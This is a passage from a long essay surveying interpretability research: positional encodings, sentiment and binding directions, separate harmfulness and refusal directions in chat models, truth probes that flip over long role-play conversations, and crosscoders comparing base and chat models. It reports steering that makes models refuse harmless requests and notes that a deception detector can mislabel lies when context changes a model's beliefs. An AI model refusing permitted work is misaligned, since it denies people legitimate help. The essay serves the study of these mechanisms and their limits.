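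This sum doesn't depend on word order, except that it is restricted to earlier tokens. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the classic remedy of giving each position its own vector, with as many entries as the token's vector. Many current models instead use rotary encodings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position. Attention scores then depend on how far apart two tokens are, and no position information is added directly to the residual stream.

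*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) compares two ways of encoding position in encoders, which read a text in both directions. In models with a separate vector for each position, a probe on the early layers recovered a token's position with an $R^2$ of 0.99, where 1 means that the probe explained all the variation. With rotary encodings, the $R^2$ never rose above 0.32. In the first kind of model, two activations for the same word will differ a little just because the word occurs at different positions.

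### Sentiment at an adjective, a noun and a comma

Sentiment is the classic case of one direction at several token positions. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) derived a direction from a few dozen adjectives in invented film reviews, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". In GPT-2 small, they found attention heads that copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the last "movie", and later heads that read all three positions to predict the next word. They then replaced the values at the adjective and the verb with those from a review of the opposite sentiment. Swapping along the sentiment direction alone reversed 58.3 per cent of the predictions, against 97 per cent for swapping along all directions, so the direction accounts for much of the effect, but not all of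 it.

They also wrote short stories in which John loves parties, Mark hates them, and the model has to predict whether John feels "excited" or "nervous" about a gala. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, they replaced what attention heads read from the phrases about parties with values from a story with the attitudes reversed. Replacing whole phrases, including their commas, reduced the gap between the model's scores for the two words by 75 per cent. Replacing only the words before the commas reduced it by 38 per cent, and replacing only the commas by 37 per cent, so the commas mattered about as much as the words before them. Punctuation mattered more when there was extra text between the phrases and the question. Full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases before them with no extra text, and 1.15 times with 22 extra tokens.

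These replacements covered everything that the heads read at a comma, so they don't show that the information lay along the sentiment direction. A test on real one-sentence film reviews provides evidence that it did. The model began with perfect accuracy on the selected reviews. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points, and removing it only at commas lowered it by 18. Replacing the entire comma activation with an average one lowered it by nearly the same amount, 19 points, which suggests that most of what the commas contributed to this task lay along the direction.

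The direction can thus represent different things as negative, such as the tone of a word at "horrible", a film at "movie", and Mark's attitude at the comma after "Mark hates parties". I think the natural description is that the direction means "negative" in each case and something else specifies what is negative.

Models don't always summarise at punctuation, though. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They zeroed the activations at full stops and question marks, and separately zeroed the activations at every other token. Punctuation was necessary and sufficient for good performance in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, in one of 24 layers of a DeepSeek model, and in no layer of a Gemma model. Even the GPT-2 result is weaker evidence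 of summarising than it appears, because the prompt ends with the question mark, where we would expect the answer to form in the last layers anyway.

Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the activation at the first full stop with the one from a different prompt, then asked about the fact in that other prompt. In the DeepSeek model, the answers matched that fact about 60 per cent of the time when they swapped at layer 4, and about 20 per cent at other layers. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect. They tested facts and rules rather than sentiment, so the original result may well hold for the models in which Tigges and colleagues found it. But a researcher who reads truth from the activation at the final full stop, as Poulis and colleagues did, can't assume that every model collects that information there.

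### Binding a property to its owner

At Mark's comma, the sentiment direction supplies "negative", but the model also has to connect it with Mark. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this problem with prompts that name only the country whose capital each person lives in, for example France for Alice and Thailand for Bob, and then ask for the city. They proposed that the model marks both members of the $k$-th pair with a binding vector, so that the activations for the name $e$ and the country $a$ are

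$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \quad \text{and} \quad f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Each $f$ term depends only on the name or country, and each $b$ term only on the pair that name or country belongs to. To find where Bob lives, the model selects the country whose binding vector corresponds to Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the model matches names to countries by their positions in the text. They edited the rotary encodings so that the model treated each name's activation as if it were at the other name's position. If the model relied on position, this should have swapped the answers, but they hardly changed. They then swapped the two countries' binding vectors without changing any positions. In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent, because the model now gave each person the other's city. Swapping the names' binding vectors as well restored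 accuracy to at least 97 per cent, while random vectors of the same size had no effect.

Binding vectors also carry over between tasks. With three people to distinguish, vectors estimated from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent accuracy on the capitals task, against 88 per cent for the task's own vectors and 33 per cent for guessing. Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task that works by a different mechanism. But on the capitals task, a component of the vector ties Thailand to Bob, and the vector's position in the text matters very little.

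Adding a binding vector works here because every name and country has its own text token. A full stop that sums up "The actor will see the chef" has to hold both people in one vector, and there addition fails, since actor + subject + chef + object is the same sum as chef + subject + actor + object. Filler-role accounts multiply instead. Each word is a filler $f$, each grammatical position is a role $r$, and Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, model the activation as

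$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^\top\Big) + b$$

where $f_i r_i^\top$ is the table of products of the entries of $f_i$ and $r_i$, and "vec" lays the summed table out as one long vector. Let "actor" be (1, 2), "chef" (3, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (1, 1). The two possible sentences give

$$\text{actor sees chef: } \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{chef sees actor: } \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

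Multiplying either table by (1, −1) recovers the subject, which is (1, 2) in the first and (3, 1) in the second. Multiplying by (0, 1) recovers the object.

Before $W$ is applied, the cosine between "actor" as subject and "actor" as object equals the cosine between the two roles, which is 0.71 here. A researcher who compared directions would count two vehicles, whereas on a filler-role account there is one filler in two roles.

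Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to activations at the full stop in three language models. Their sentences used 77 occupations and five verbs in a fixed template, and the fit reached an $R^2$ above 0.60 in each model. They then built subject and object probes from the fitted formula, and these largely matched the accuracy of ordinary trained probes. They also swapped one subject for another by adding the difference the formula predicts, and the effects at each layer and position correlated almost perfectly with those of swapping real activations.

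These results suggest that the subject and object probes draw on shared fillers, but I doubt that they establish it. In the swapping experiments, each filler had 128 dimensions and there were only 82 words, so $W$ can send every combination of word and role to whatever vector fits best. The formula could therefore fit well even if "actor" as subject and "actor" as object had unrelated directions in the model. An exploratory experiment gives better evidence. Zhang and McCoy left some combinations out of the fitting, and the formula still generalised to them, which it could not have done if the directions were unrelated.

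### Harmfulness and refusal

Sentiment had one direction at several positions, but two directions can also be mistaken for one because they respond to the same prompts. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined chat models, which receive a user's instruction followed by a few fixed markers that introduce the reply. Earlier studies had mostly read the model's activations at the last marker, and often took the refusal direction they found there to represent harmfulness. But removing the markers lowered the refusal rate for harmful instructions from 96 to 58.9 per cent in a Llama 3 model, and by about 15 points in a Llama 2 and a Qwen 2 model. Part of the refusal therefore seems to form only once the model reaches the markers.

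Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last marker with those at the last token of the instruction itself. At each position they computed one average activation for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it accepted. Then they checked which average was closer to the activations for harmful instructions that the model accepted and for harmless ones that it refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" At the end of the instruction, these activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. At the last marker they grouped by whether the model refused, although in Llama 2 this happened only in later layers.

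The difference between the two averages gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2 their cosine similarity is about 0.1, which is higher than the 0.016 typical of random vectors with this many dimensions but far too low for them to be the same direction. Steering with either one can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94 per cent of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100 per cent, though in the other two models the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect.

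To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each instruction, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas steering towards refusal generally left it at "No". Steering towards harmfulness also caused refusals in the earlier test, which it shouldn't have done if the direction simply promoted agreeable words.

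Suppose a researcher pooled the activations from both positions and computed a single direction from the refused harmful and accepted harmless requests. She would get the average of the two directions. If they have equal length and a cosine of 0.1, the average has a cosine of $\sqrt{1.1/2} \approx 0.74$ with each, so it would look like a reasonable approximation of either. It would probably also pass an ordinary steering test, since both of its parts cause refusals. Only the awkward cases and the added question would reveal that she had merged two representations.

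Zhao and colleagues present their result as an existence proof and allow that harmfulness and refusal may also be interleaved. They find refusal most clearly at the last marker, but harmfulness may also be present there.

### Moving a vector

A more direct test is to take a vector from one position and put it at another. In the party story, let $h_i$ be the activation at Mark's comma, $h_j$ the activation at John's, and $d$ a sentiment direction of length 1. The researcher replaces $h_j$ with

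$$h_j' = h_j + (d \cdot h_i - d \cdot h_j)\,d$$

and leaves everything else at John's comma as it was. If the model now predicts that John feels "nervous", the same value along the same direction does the same job at both commas, and something else at John's comma makes it about John. Tigges and colleagues came close to this, but they took their replacements from the corresponding comma in a reversed story, so they didn't test a move between commas.

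Moving the whole activation is a different experiment, because it also moves whatever links the activation to the entity it belongs to. Feng and Steinhardt effectively did this when they swapped the positions of activations, and the model still matched each name with its original country.

A failed move is harder to interpret. If nothing changes, the vector may mean something different at its new position, or later layers may not read that position at all. The second explanation could easily account for the lack of effect at the first full stop in the Gemma model. Tigges and colleagues guarded against this problem by holding the attention weights fixed, so that attention couldn't shift to other positions. A researcher can also first insert a vector that belongs at the new position and should change the answer. If that has no effect either, the failed move is not evidence about what the original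 vector means there.

A successful replacement can also mislead, because a whole activation may hold several pointers to the same answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, give a model the list "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and ask about Tim. They then replace the activation at the last token with one from another list, in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The model should answer "jam" if the imported activation stands for "the second pair", "ale" if it stands for "Ann", and "pie" if it points straight to the word "pie". With 20 pairs, the model answered by position at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of its answers, and the other two pointers had more influence.

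With short lists, the activation at the end of a question mainly reflects where the relevant fact comes in the list. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, used lists of four facts and moved this activation from one list to another with different names and foods. If the original question was about the second fact, the model tended to answer with the second fact of the new list. Across questions, the answer matched the fact in the same place in the new list in 80.9 per cent of cases for a Qwen model, 72.0 per cent for a Gemma model and 51.3 per cent for a Llama model. The relevant order is that of the facts, not the words or names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name, but a question about her puts the model in the state for the second fact.

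These figures come from one layer in each model, layer 22 for Gemma. At layer 23, the same move made Gemma begin its answer with the first token of the old list's answer in 67.0 per cent of cases. A researcher who had tested only layer 23 would have concluded that the activation stood for a food, although at layer 22 it stood for a place in a list.

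## Can the content of one direction change during a conversation?

A probe that reads one layer at one kind of position can still give different results depending on the earlier conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction along which true answers scored higher than false ones at the start of a chat. By the end, false answers scored higher on questions about the chat's topic. Either the direction had come to represent something else, or the model had changed its classification of the answers.

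### How the experiment works

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3, a chat model from Google, in its version with 27 billion parameters. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true. This gave them as many questions with a true "Yes" as with a true "No". Some questions were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are the felt qualities of conscious experience.)

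The researchers showed the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. This let them compare both answers, including the one the model would not have given. They then fitted a logistic probe to separate true from false answers, using 90 per cent of the generic questions with no conversation before them.

Let $\phi(q, a)$ be the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, before $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. If $a_i^+$ is the true answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the false one, then

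$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big(\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big)$$

If a question's true answer scores 3 and its false answer scores −2, the question contributes 5 to the margin. If the scores after a conversation are −1 and 2, it contributes −3. Lowering both scores equally doesn't change the contribution.

Since $\phi$ is $w \cdot h$ plus a constant, the margin is also

$$w \cdot \sum_i (h_i^+ - h_i^-)$$

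where $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the activations at the two answers. The researchers fit $w$ once and then keep it fixed. A negative margin therefore means that the activations have moved relative to a fixed line, and leaves open what the line stands for.

### Opposite day

In the first test, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In the scripted reply, the assistant plays along by denying that it is opposite day. Two more exchanges follow with false answers, such as the claim that the Earth is larger than the sun. On science questions held out from the probe's training, the margin shrank after the announcement and became negative over the next two exchanges. A direction that separated ethical from unethical answers also flipped, and a Qwen 3 model with 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern with more noise.

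The model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent, so the probe may just have tracked the answer the model was about to give. To prevent this, Lampinen and colleagues refitted the probe on training data that included opposite-day versions of the generic questions, labelled according to the real facts. They used this second probe for the long conversations.

### Long conversations, arguments and stories

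In one conversation, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers pasted both conversations into Gemma's context as though Gemma had produced them, and then asked their questions.

| Questions | Earlier context | Model's accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | None | 99.0% | Positive |
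| General facts | Opposite day | 11.8% | Negative (first probe) |
| General facts | Consciousness conversation | 95.0% | Positive |
| General facts | Chakra conversation | 95.0% | Positive |
| Consciousness | None | 86.4% | Positive |
| Consciousness | Consciousness conversation | 36.4% | Negative |
| Chakras | None | 77.8% | Positive |
| Chakras | Chakra conversation | 0% | Negative |

The general facts in the table don't include questions about the model's identity, such as "Are you a large language model?" Accuracy on those questions fell from 90.0 to 63.3 per cent in the chakra conversation, which might be expected because the chatbot had just called itself a god.

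The results were similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. The flip appeared about a third of the way through the model, where truth first becomes reliably readable, and continued through the later layers. It was somewhat weaker in a version with 12 billion parameters and almost absent in one with 4 billion, possibly because the smallest model is worse at using a long context.

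Lampinen and colleagues also used a dialogue, written by a large language model, in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin moved back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. In another test, they added to the chakra conversation an exchange in which the chatbot criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions recovered much of the way but did not become positive.

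Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. It hardly changed after Gemma had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and it moved somewhat further after a story about a language model named Gemma that becomes conscious. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few conversations and few concepts, because each conversation needs its own set of questions.

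### Three readings of the flip

One reading is that the direction's content changed, from truth at the start to perhaps falsehood at the end, much as "gift" means a present in English and poison in German. Another is that its content was always something like "true for the role being played", and the model came to play a role for which different answers are true. The remaining possibility is that the probe never isolated a vehicle. Its direction may mix several quantities that agree on the training questions but differ later in the conversation.

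The probe's scores on general factual questions count against a change of content. At the end of the chakra conversation, it still scored true answers to these questions above false ones. If the direction had come to mean "false", those scores should have reversed too. Saying that it now means "true" for physics and "false" for chakras requires two contents where one would do. The role reading explains the difference easily, because someone who believes in chakras can still deny that sound travels through a vacuum. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled generic questions in these conversations, which favours stable scores. But the order of the results was the same across the later layers, and the model's answers to general questions stayed accurate.

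The role reading also best fits the two-sided argument. If the direction's content changed, it had to change back and forth as the model switched sides. A system can switch between ways of processing a state, so this is possible, but the changed-content reading doesn't predict it. The two-sided argument also rules out a simple version of the mixture reading, in which the probe detects agreement with everything said so far, because the context contains both sides' claims. It doesn't rule out a version in which the probe detects agreement with the current speaker's earlier claims, since that would produce the same pattern.

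Under the role interpretation, the stories have little effect because the model tells them as an author and then answers in its usual role. If the probe responded only to subject matter, its output should have changed about as much for the stories as for the conversations. The comparison is imperfect, though, because each story was a single reply, while the conversations developed over several exchanges.

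The answer to a consciousness question such as "Do you experience qualia?" also depends on who "you" refers to. If the model is playing a conscious character, "Yes" may be the true answer about that character. The direction could then mean "true" throughout the conversation, while "you" comes to refer to someone else. This explanation works less well for questions about chakras, because their answers don't depend on who is answering.

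A later study weakens the case for the role reading. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to play 15 historical characters, including Darwin. They compared false claims that each character would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light waves, with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. The model adopted the character's identity in every test. For all 15 characters, the prompt shifted the truth probe's scores in favour of the believed falsehoods, but only slightly, and those scores stayed outside the range of true statements.

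If the probe had measured "true for the role being played", the falsehoods the character believed should have scored as true. Sturgeon and colleagues tested statements in the user's turn, so the direction might have had that meaning only in the character's own words. However, they report much the same results for statements in the model's turn. The difference from Gemma could still be due to the model, the probe, or a short prompt having a weaker effect than a long conversation.

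### Why the training questions can't settle it

Suppose that an answer's activation contains two quantities. Let $t$ be 1 if the answer is true and −1 if it is false, and let $r$ be 1 if the current role would accept the answer and −1 if it would reject it. A probe might compute

$$\phi = \alpha t + (1 - \alpha) r$$

for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Without any earlier conversation, the role is that of a truthful assistant, so $t = r$ and every value of $\alpha$ gives the same score. Adding opposite-day examples needn't help, because someone who says false things as a game still knows that they are false. But in the chakra conversation, a true answer that the role rejects has $t = 1$ and $r = -1$, so its score is $2\alpha - 1$. This is negative whenever $\alpha$ is below one half, even though the model still carries $t$ unchanged.

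The role reading corresponds to $\alpha = 0$, and values between 0 and 1 are mixtures. The topic questions can't distinguish these possibilities, because they mostly set a true answer that the role rejects against a false one that it accepts. Adding the other two kinds of claim would separate the readings. The table gives the predicted scores for claims about the topic at the end of the conversation:

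| Claim | Content changed to "false" | True for the role | Mixture with $\alpha = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the role accepts it | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| True, but the role rejects it | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| False, but the role accepts it | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| False, and the role rejects it | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Sturgeon and colleagues wrote statements of all four kinds for their historical characters, so one could do the same for a believer in chakras. Training a new probe on conversations with many roles and testing it on roles it has not seen would also help. If that probe still tracked the facts, the model would have a representation of truth that doesn't depend on the role and that the original probe missed.

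There is some evidence that high accuracy without context isn't enough to identify a single direction. Lampinen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives "Yes" and "No" opposite scores, without using labels for which answers are true. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90 per cent of held-out general questions correctly in an empty context. In long conversations, many of these directions did worse than chance even on general questions, where the supervised probe remained reliable.

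A probe can fail when only the format of the text changes. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a truth probe on plain text and tested it on the same kinds of statements in a chat format. At layer 56 it still scored 0.92 for ranking true statements above false ones, but at layers 24 to 30 it fell to chance. Because this happened without any role or conversation, a probe's failure in a new context is weak evidence that the model represents truth differently there.

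### Does the model process the direction differently?

In Shea's "barn" example, one vehicle has two contents because English and Swedish speakers use the word differently. To show that a direction's content changed during a conversation, we would likewise need evidence that later parts of the model process it differently by the end. A flipped probe score can't provide this evidence, because the score depends only on the activation at the layer where the probe reads. It would be the same if someone deleted every later layer.

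Lampinen and colleagues tested later processing by steering with a different direction. They took activations from the token just before the answer and found the direction that best predicted whether the correct answer was "Yes". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakra conversation, it made the model more likely to answer "No". In the consciousness conversation, it still made "Yes" more likely.

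The reversal suggests that the model uses this direction differently after the chakra conversation, but it doesn't establish that the direction's content changed. A model could represent "the true answer is yes" both in an ordinary chat and on opposite day, and answer "Yes" in the first case and "No" in the second. The direction would then have the same content but a different effect on the answer. The result also concerns a different direction from the one that flipped, at a different position. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether their original direction affects the model's behaviour, and that they don't know the mechanism behind the flip.

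To test the original direction, a researcher could follow each answer with the question "Was that correct?" At the answer token, she would set the component along the direction to the value typical of true answers and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If this makes the model more likely to say that the answer was correct both before and after the conversation, the direction has the same function throughout. If the effects before and after are opposite, that would provide the evidence that the changed-content reading currently lacks. If the change has no effect but replacing the whole activation does, the probe probably failed to identify the vehicle. The follow-up question must be neutral because, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, asking a question may itself change the role that the model plays.

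The choice between the readings matters for lie detection. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns against assuming that a model's belief inferred in one context holds in another. A developer who assumed this could label a statement as a lie when the prompt had changed what the model believed.

### Context rearranges the later layers

A fixed probe is more likely to fail where context changes the activations a lot. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, studied how context changes activations in a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters. They placed 36 common words, such as "apple" and "milk", at random on a six-by-six grid, and made long sequences by moving from each word to one of its neighbours. Early in a sequence, the model's next-word predictions hardly distinguished neighbours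 from other words. After about 1,000 tokens, they strongly favoured neighbours.

Hosseini and colleagues plotted the average activation for each word at three of the model's 46 layers. At layer 2, the arrangement of the words didn't change as the sequence grew. At layers 22 and 44 it reorganised, although the weights were fixed, and at layer 44 it came closest to the grid. Lampinen and colleagues could read truth reliably only after the early layers, so their probe also worked in layers where context can have this kind of effect. But Hosseini and colleagues' plots show only two dimensions, and their task is far simpler than a conversation.

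The study also measured how straight a path the activations follow from one text token to the next. If $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$ is the step between neighbouring tokens at one layer, the bend at that point is the angle

$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1} \cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1} \rVert \, \lVert v_k \rVert}\right)$$

which is zero when the path is straight. In the grid task, longer contexts straightened the path in the middle layers, and the model's predictions improved at the same time. When the model learned from examples to name a country's capital, the path through the answers didn't become straighter as examples accumulated. So there may be no single correction that would adapt a probe to every context. Hosseini and colleagues tested only Gemma 2 models and didn't intervene on the geometry, so the straightening may accompany better predictions without causing them.

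### What sparse autoencoders assume

Researchers usually label each latent of a sparse autoencoder once and apply the label wherever the latent is active. Lampinen and colleagues object that this assumes a fixed meaning throughout a text, and cite Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, for a similar warning. But Lubana and colleagues criticise a different assumption. The training objective adds up a reconstruction error and a penalty for each text token separately, which amounts to assuming that

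$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t)$$

where $z_t$ lists the latents' activations at token $t$. In other words, the latents active at one token reveal nothing about those at the next, and the typical number of active latents is the same throughout the text.

Neither assumption holds for the Llama and Gemma models that Lubana and colleagues measured. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rose steadily along a text, and the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance at a given token. These results don't show that any latent changes its meaning, because a latent for London could stay active through a whole paragraph, violating independence, and still mean London at every token.

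A different problem is that the limit on active latents can make an unchanged representation look changed to a researcher who tracks only latents. Lubana and colleagues proved that if activations can vary locally in at least as many ways as the number of latents allowed to be active, an accurate autoencoder must describe some neighbouring activations with different sets of latents. Activations become more complex as context builds up, so one latent may replace another even though the model still represents the same thing in the same way.

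Lubana and colleagues therefore designed an autoencoder that splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part, and requires only the new part to be sparse. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, they compared the autoencoder's output with the slowly changing part of the model's activations. The similarity was 0.75 for the predictable part and at most 0.37 for standard autoencoders. A role usually lasts for many tokens, so if the role is what flips a truth probe's output, most of its effect should appear in the predictable part.

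## Does a representation survive further training?

Further training changes a model's weights, whereas a conversation changes only its activations. A researcher who finds a truth direction both before and after fine-tuning can compare the two models to determine whether the later direction resembles the earlier one. To determine whether the later direction descends from the earlier one, meaning that training turned one into the other through a series of small changes, she also needs to know what happened during training.

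The answers can differ. Training might erase a direction and later produce a very similar one that did not develop from the first. It might also turn a direction slightly with each update until it is perpendicular to where it began, so that the later direction descends from the earlier one but no longer resembles it. A similar problem arose between layers, where the removal test could distinguish a component left over from layer 20 from one computed afresh at layer 30. The equivalent test here would be to delete the truth direction from a checkpoint, resume training on the same data, and see whether the direction returns. That takes a lot of compute, and researchers have mostly compared saved models instead.

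### How a crosscoder compares two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed crosscoders for comparing both layers and models. Take a base model $B$ and a chat model $C$ fine-tuned from it. Both process the same text, and the researcher records their activations $h^B$ and $h^C$ at the same layer. Each latent $k$ has a single activation $z_k$ for both models but a separate decoder vector for each, $d_k^B$ and $d_k^C$. If $\hat h^B$ and $\hat h^C$ are the rebuilt activations, training minimises

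$$\lVert h^B - \hat h^B \rVert^2 + \lVert h^C - \hat h^C \rVert^2 + \mu \sum_k z_k \big(\lVert d_k^B \rVert + \lVert d_k^C \rVert\big)$$

The first two terms measure the reconstruction error. The last term is a sparsity penalty of strength $\mu$, which keeps most latents inactive on any given text.

If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, the penalty shrinks its base vector to nothing. Researchers therefore sort latents by the relative lengths of their two vectors:

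$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_k^C \rVert - \lVert d_k^B \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_k^C \rVert, \lVert d_k^B \rVert\big)}\right)$$

This value is 0 when the chat vector is zero, 0.5 when the vectors are equally long, and 1 when the base vector is zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent base-only below 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only above 0.9.

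Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand specific to each model and the rest shared by both. Taken at face value, this result means that about 99 per cent of the latents survived fine-tuning.

### One index, two vectors

A shared latent can have different decoder vectors in the two models. Suppose the base model represents a quantity along (1, 0) and the chat model along (0, 1). A latent with those two decoder vectors reconstructs both activations exactly. It has a $\Delta$ of 0.5 and the same penalty as a latent with two identical vectors, because the penalty depends only on the vectors' lengths. The same would be true if the chat model's vector were (−1, 0), the opposite of the base model's.

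Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders count two states as the same feature if they are active on the same data. When they compared the two vectors of each shared latent, almost all the pairs were closely aligned, but a few thousand had very low or negative correlations. They suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way, but they did not investigate further.

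The single activation $z_k$ also hides changes in how strongly a text activates a direction. Suppose both models use the same direction for truth on other texts, but one text produces a truth component of size 4 in the chat model and none in the base model. One shared latent can't represent this because it has to be equally active in both models. The crosscoder will either describe the base model wrongly on that text or use an additional latent for the difference.

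### Latents that only look new

The sparsity penalty can also make an old latent look new. Minder and colleagues describe two ways in which this happens.

In what they call complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak base vector altogether. Suppose that a component has length 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and let $u$ be the length that the crosscoder assigns to it in the base model. The part of the loss that depends on $u$ is

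$$(0.4 - u)^2 + \mu u$$

With $\mu = 1$, this is smallest at $u = 0$. The same calculation for the chat model gives a length of 1.5, so $\Delta$ is 1. The latent therefore counts as chat-only, even though the base model contains a fifth as much of the component as the chat model does.

The other problem is latent decoupling. A concept that both models represent identically can appear in the dictionary either as one shared latent or as a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active on the same texts. The penalty is $z(\lVert d^B \rVert + \lVert d^C \rVert)$ either way, so training does not favour the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

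To detect these errors, they took each supposedly chat-only latent and measured how much of it was present in the base model's activations. They looked for the multiple $\beta^B$ of the latent's chat contribution that best fits the base activations,

$$\beta^B = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \lVert \beta\, z_k(x)\, d_k^C - h^B(x) \rVert^2$$

then calculated $\beta^C$ in the same way and divided the first by the second. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.4/2 = 0.2, provided that nothing else in the activations overlaps with the component. They repeated the calculation separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder had rebuilt and the part that it had missed. A high ratio in the missed part is a sign of shrinkage, and a high ratio in the rebuilt part is a sign of decoupling.

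They applied this test to the middle layer of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and its chat version. The ordinary crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed. A latent passed if its ratio was below 0.2 in the missed part and below 0.5 in the rebuilt part, so even a "chat-specific" latent could be partly present in the base model. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an update from Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, gives another reason for caution, because latents exclusive to one model tended to be active on many unrelated texts and were hard to interpret.

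Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. Their BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of texts, an average of 100 per token. The limit doesn't push short vectors towards zero, and splitting a shared concept now uses two of the limited places instead of one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only latents passed the test.

They also checked whether the new latents account for the chat model's behaviour. They added latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how close the predictions came to the unmodified chat model's. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta$, the upper half closed 50 per cent of the gap in predictions at the start of replies, and the lower half closed 6 per cent. In the original crosscoder, latents with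 a higher $\Delta$ did no better than those with a lower one.

Even the full set of latents closed only 59 per cent of the gap over whole replies. The crosscoder's reconstruction error accounted for slightly more of the difference than its latents did, so a list of changed latents leaves out much of what fine-tuning changed.

A latent that passes every test may still not be a new vehicle. Minder and colleagues consider a concept that has the same direction in the base and chat models but is active on more texts in the chat model. Their ideal crosscoder would give this concept a shared latent for the texts where it is active in both models, and a chat-only latent with exactly the same direction for the additional texts. One chat-only latent they found is active when the user says something false. Chat training may have created a state for this, or it may have caused an existing state for falsehood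 to occur in more situations. They acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Narrow fine-tuning

BatchTopK has its own bias, toward shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. This bias is a disadvantage when fine-tuning has changed the model only a little, as in experiments that train a model on bad financial advice or on a single false fact.

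Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, modified the method for such cases. They reserved 20 per cent of the latents for what the models share and used the others for differences, with a separate limit on how many of each could be active. They then added a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (h^{F} - h^{B}) - \sum_{k \in N} z_k\,(d_k^{F} - d_k^{B}) \Big\rVert^2$$

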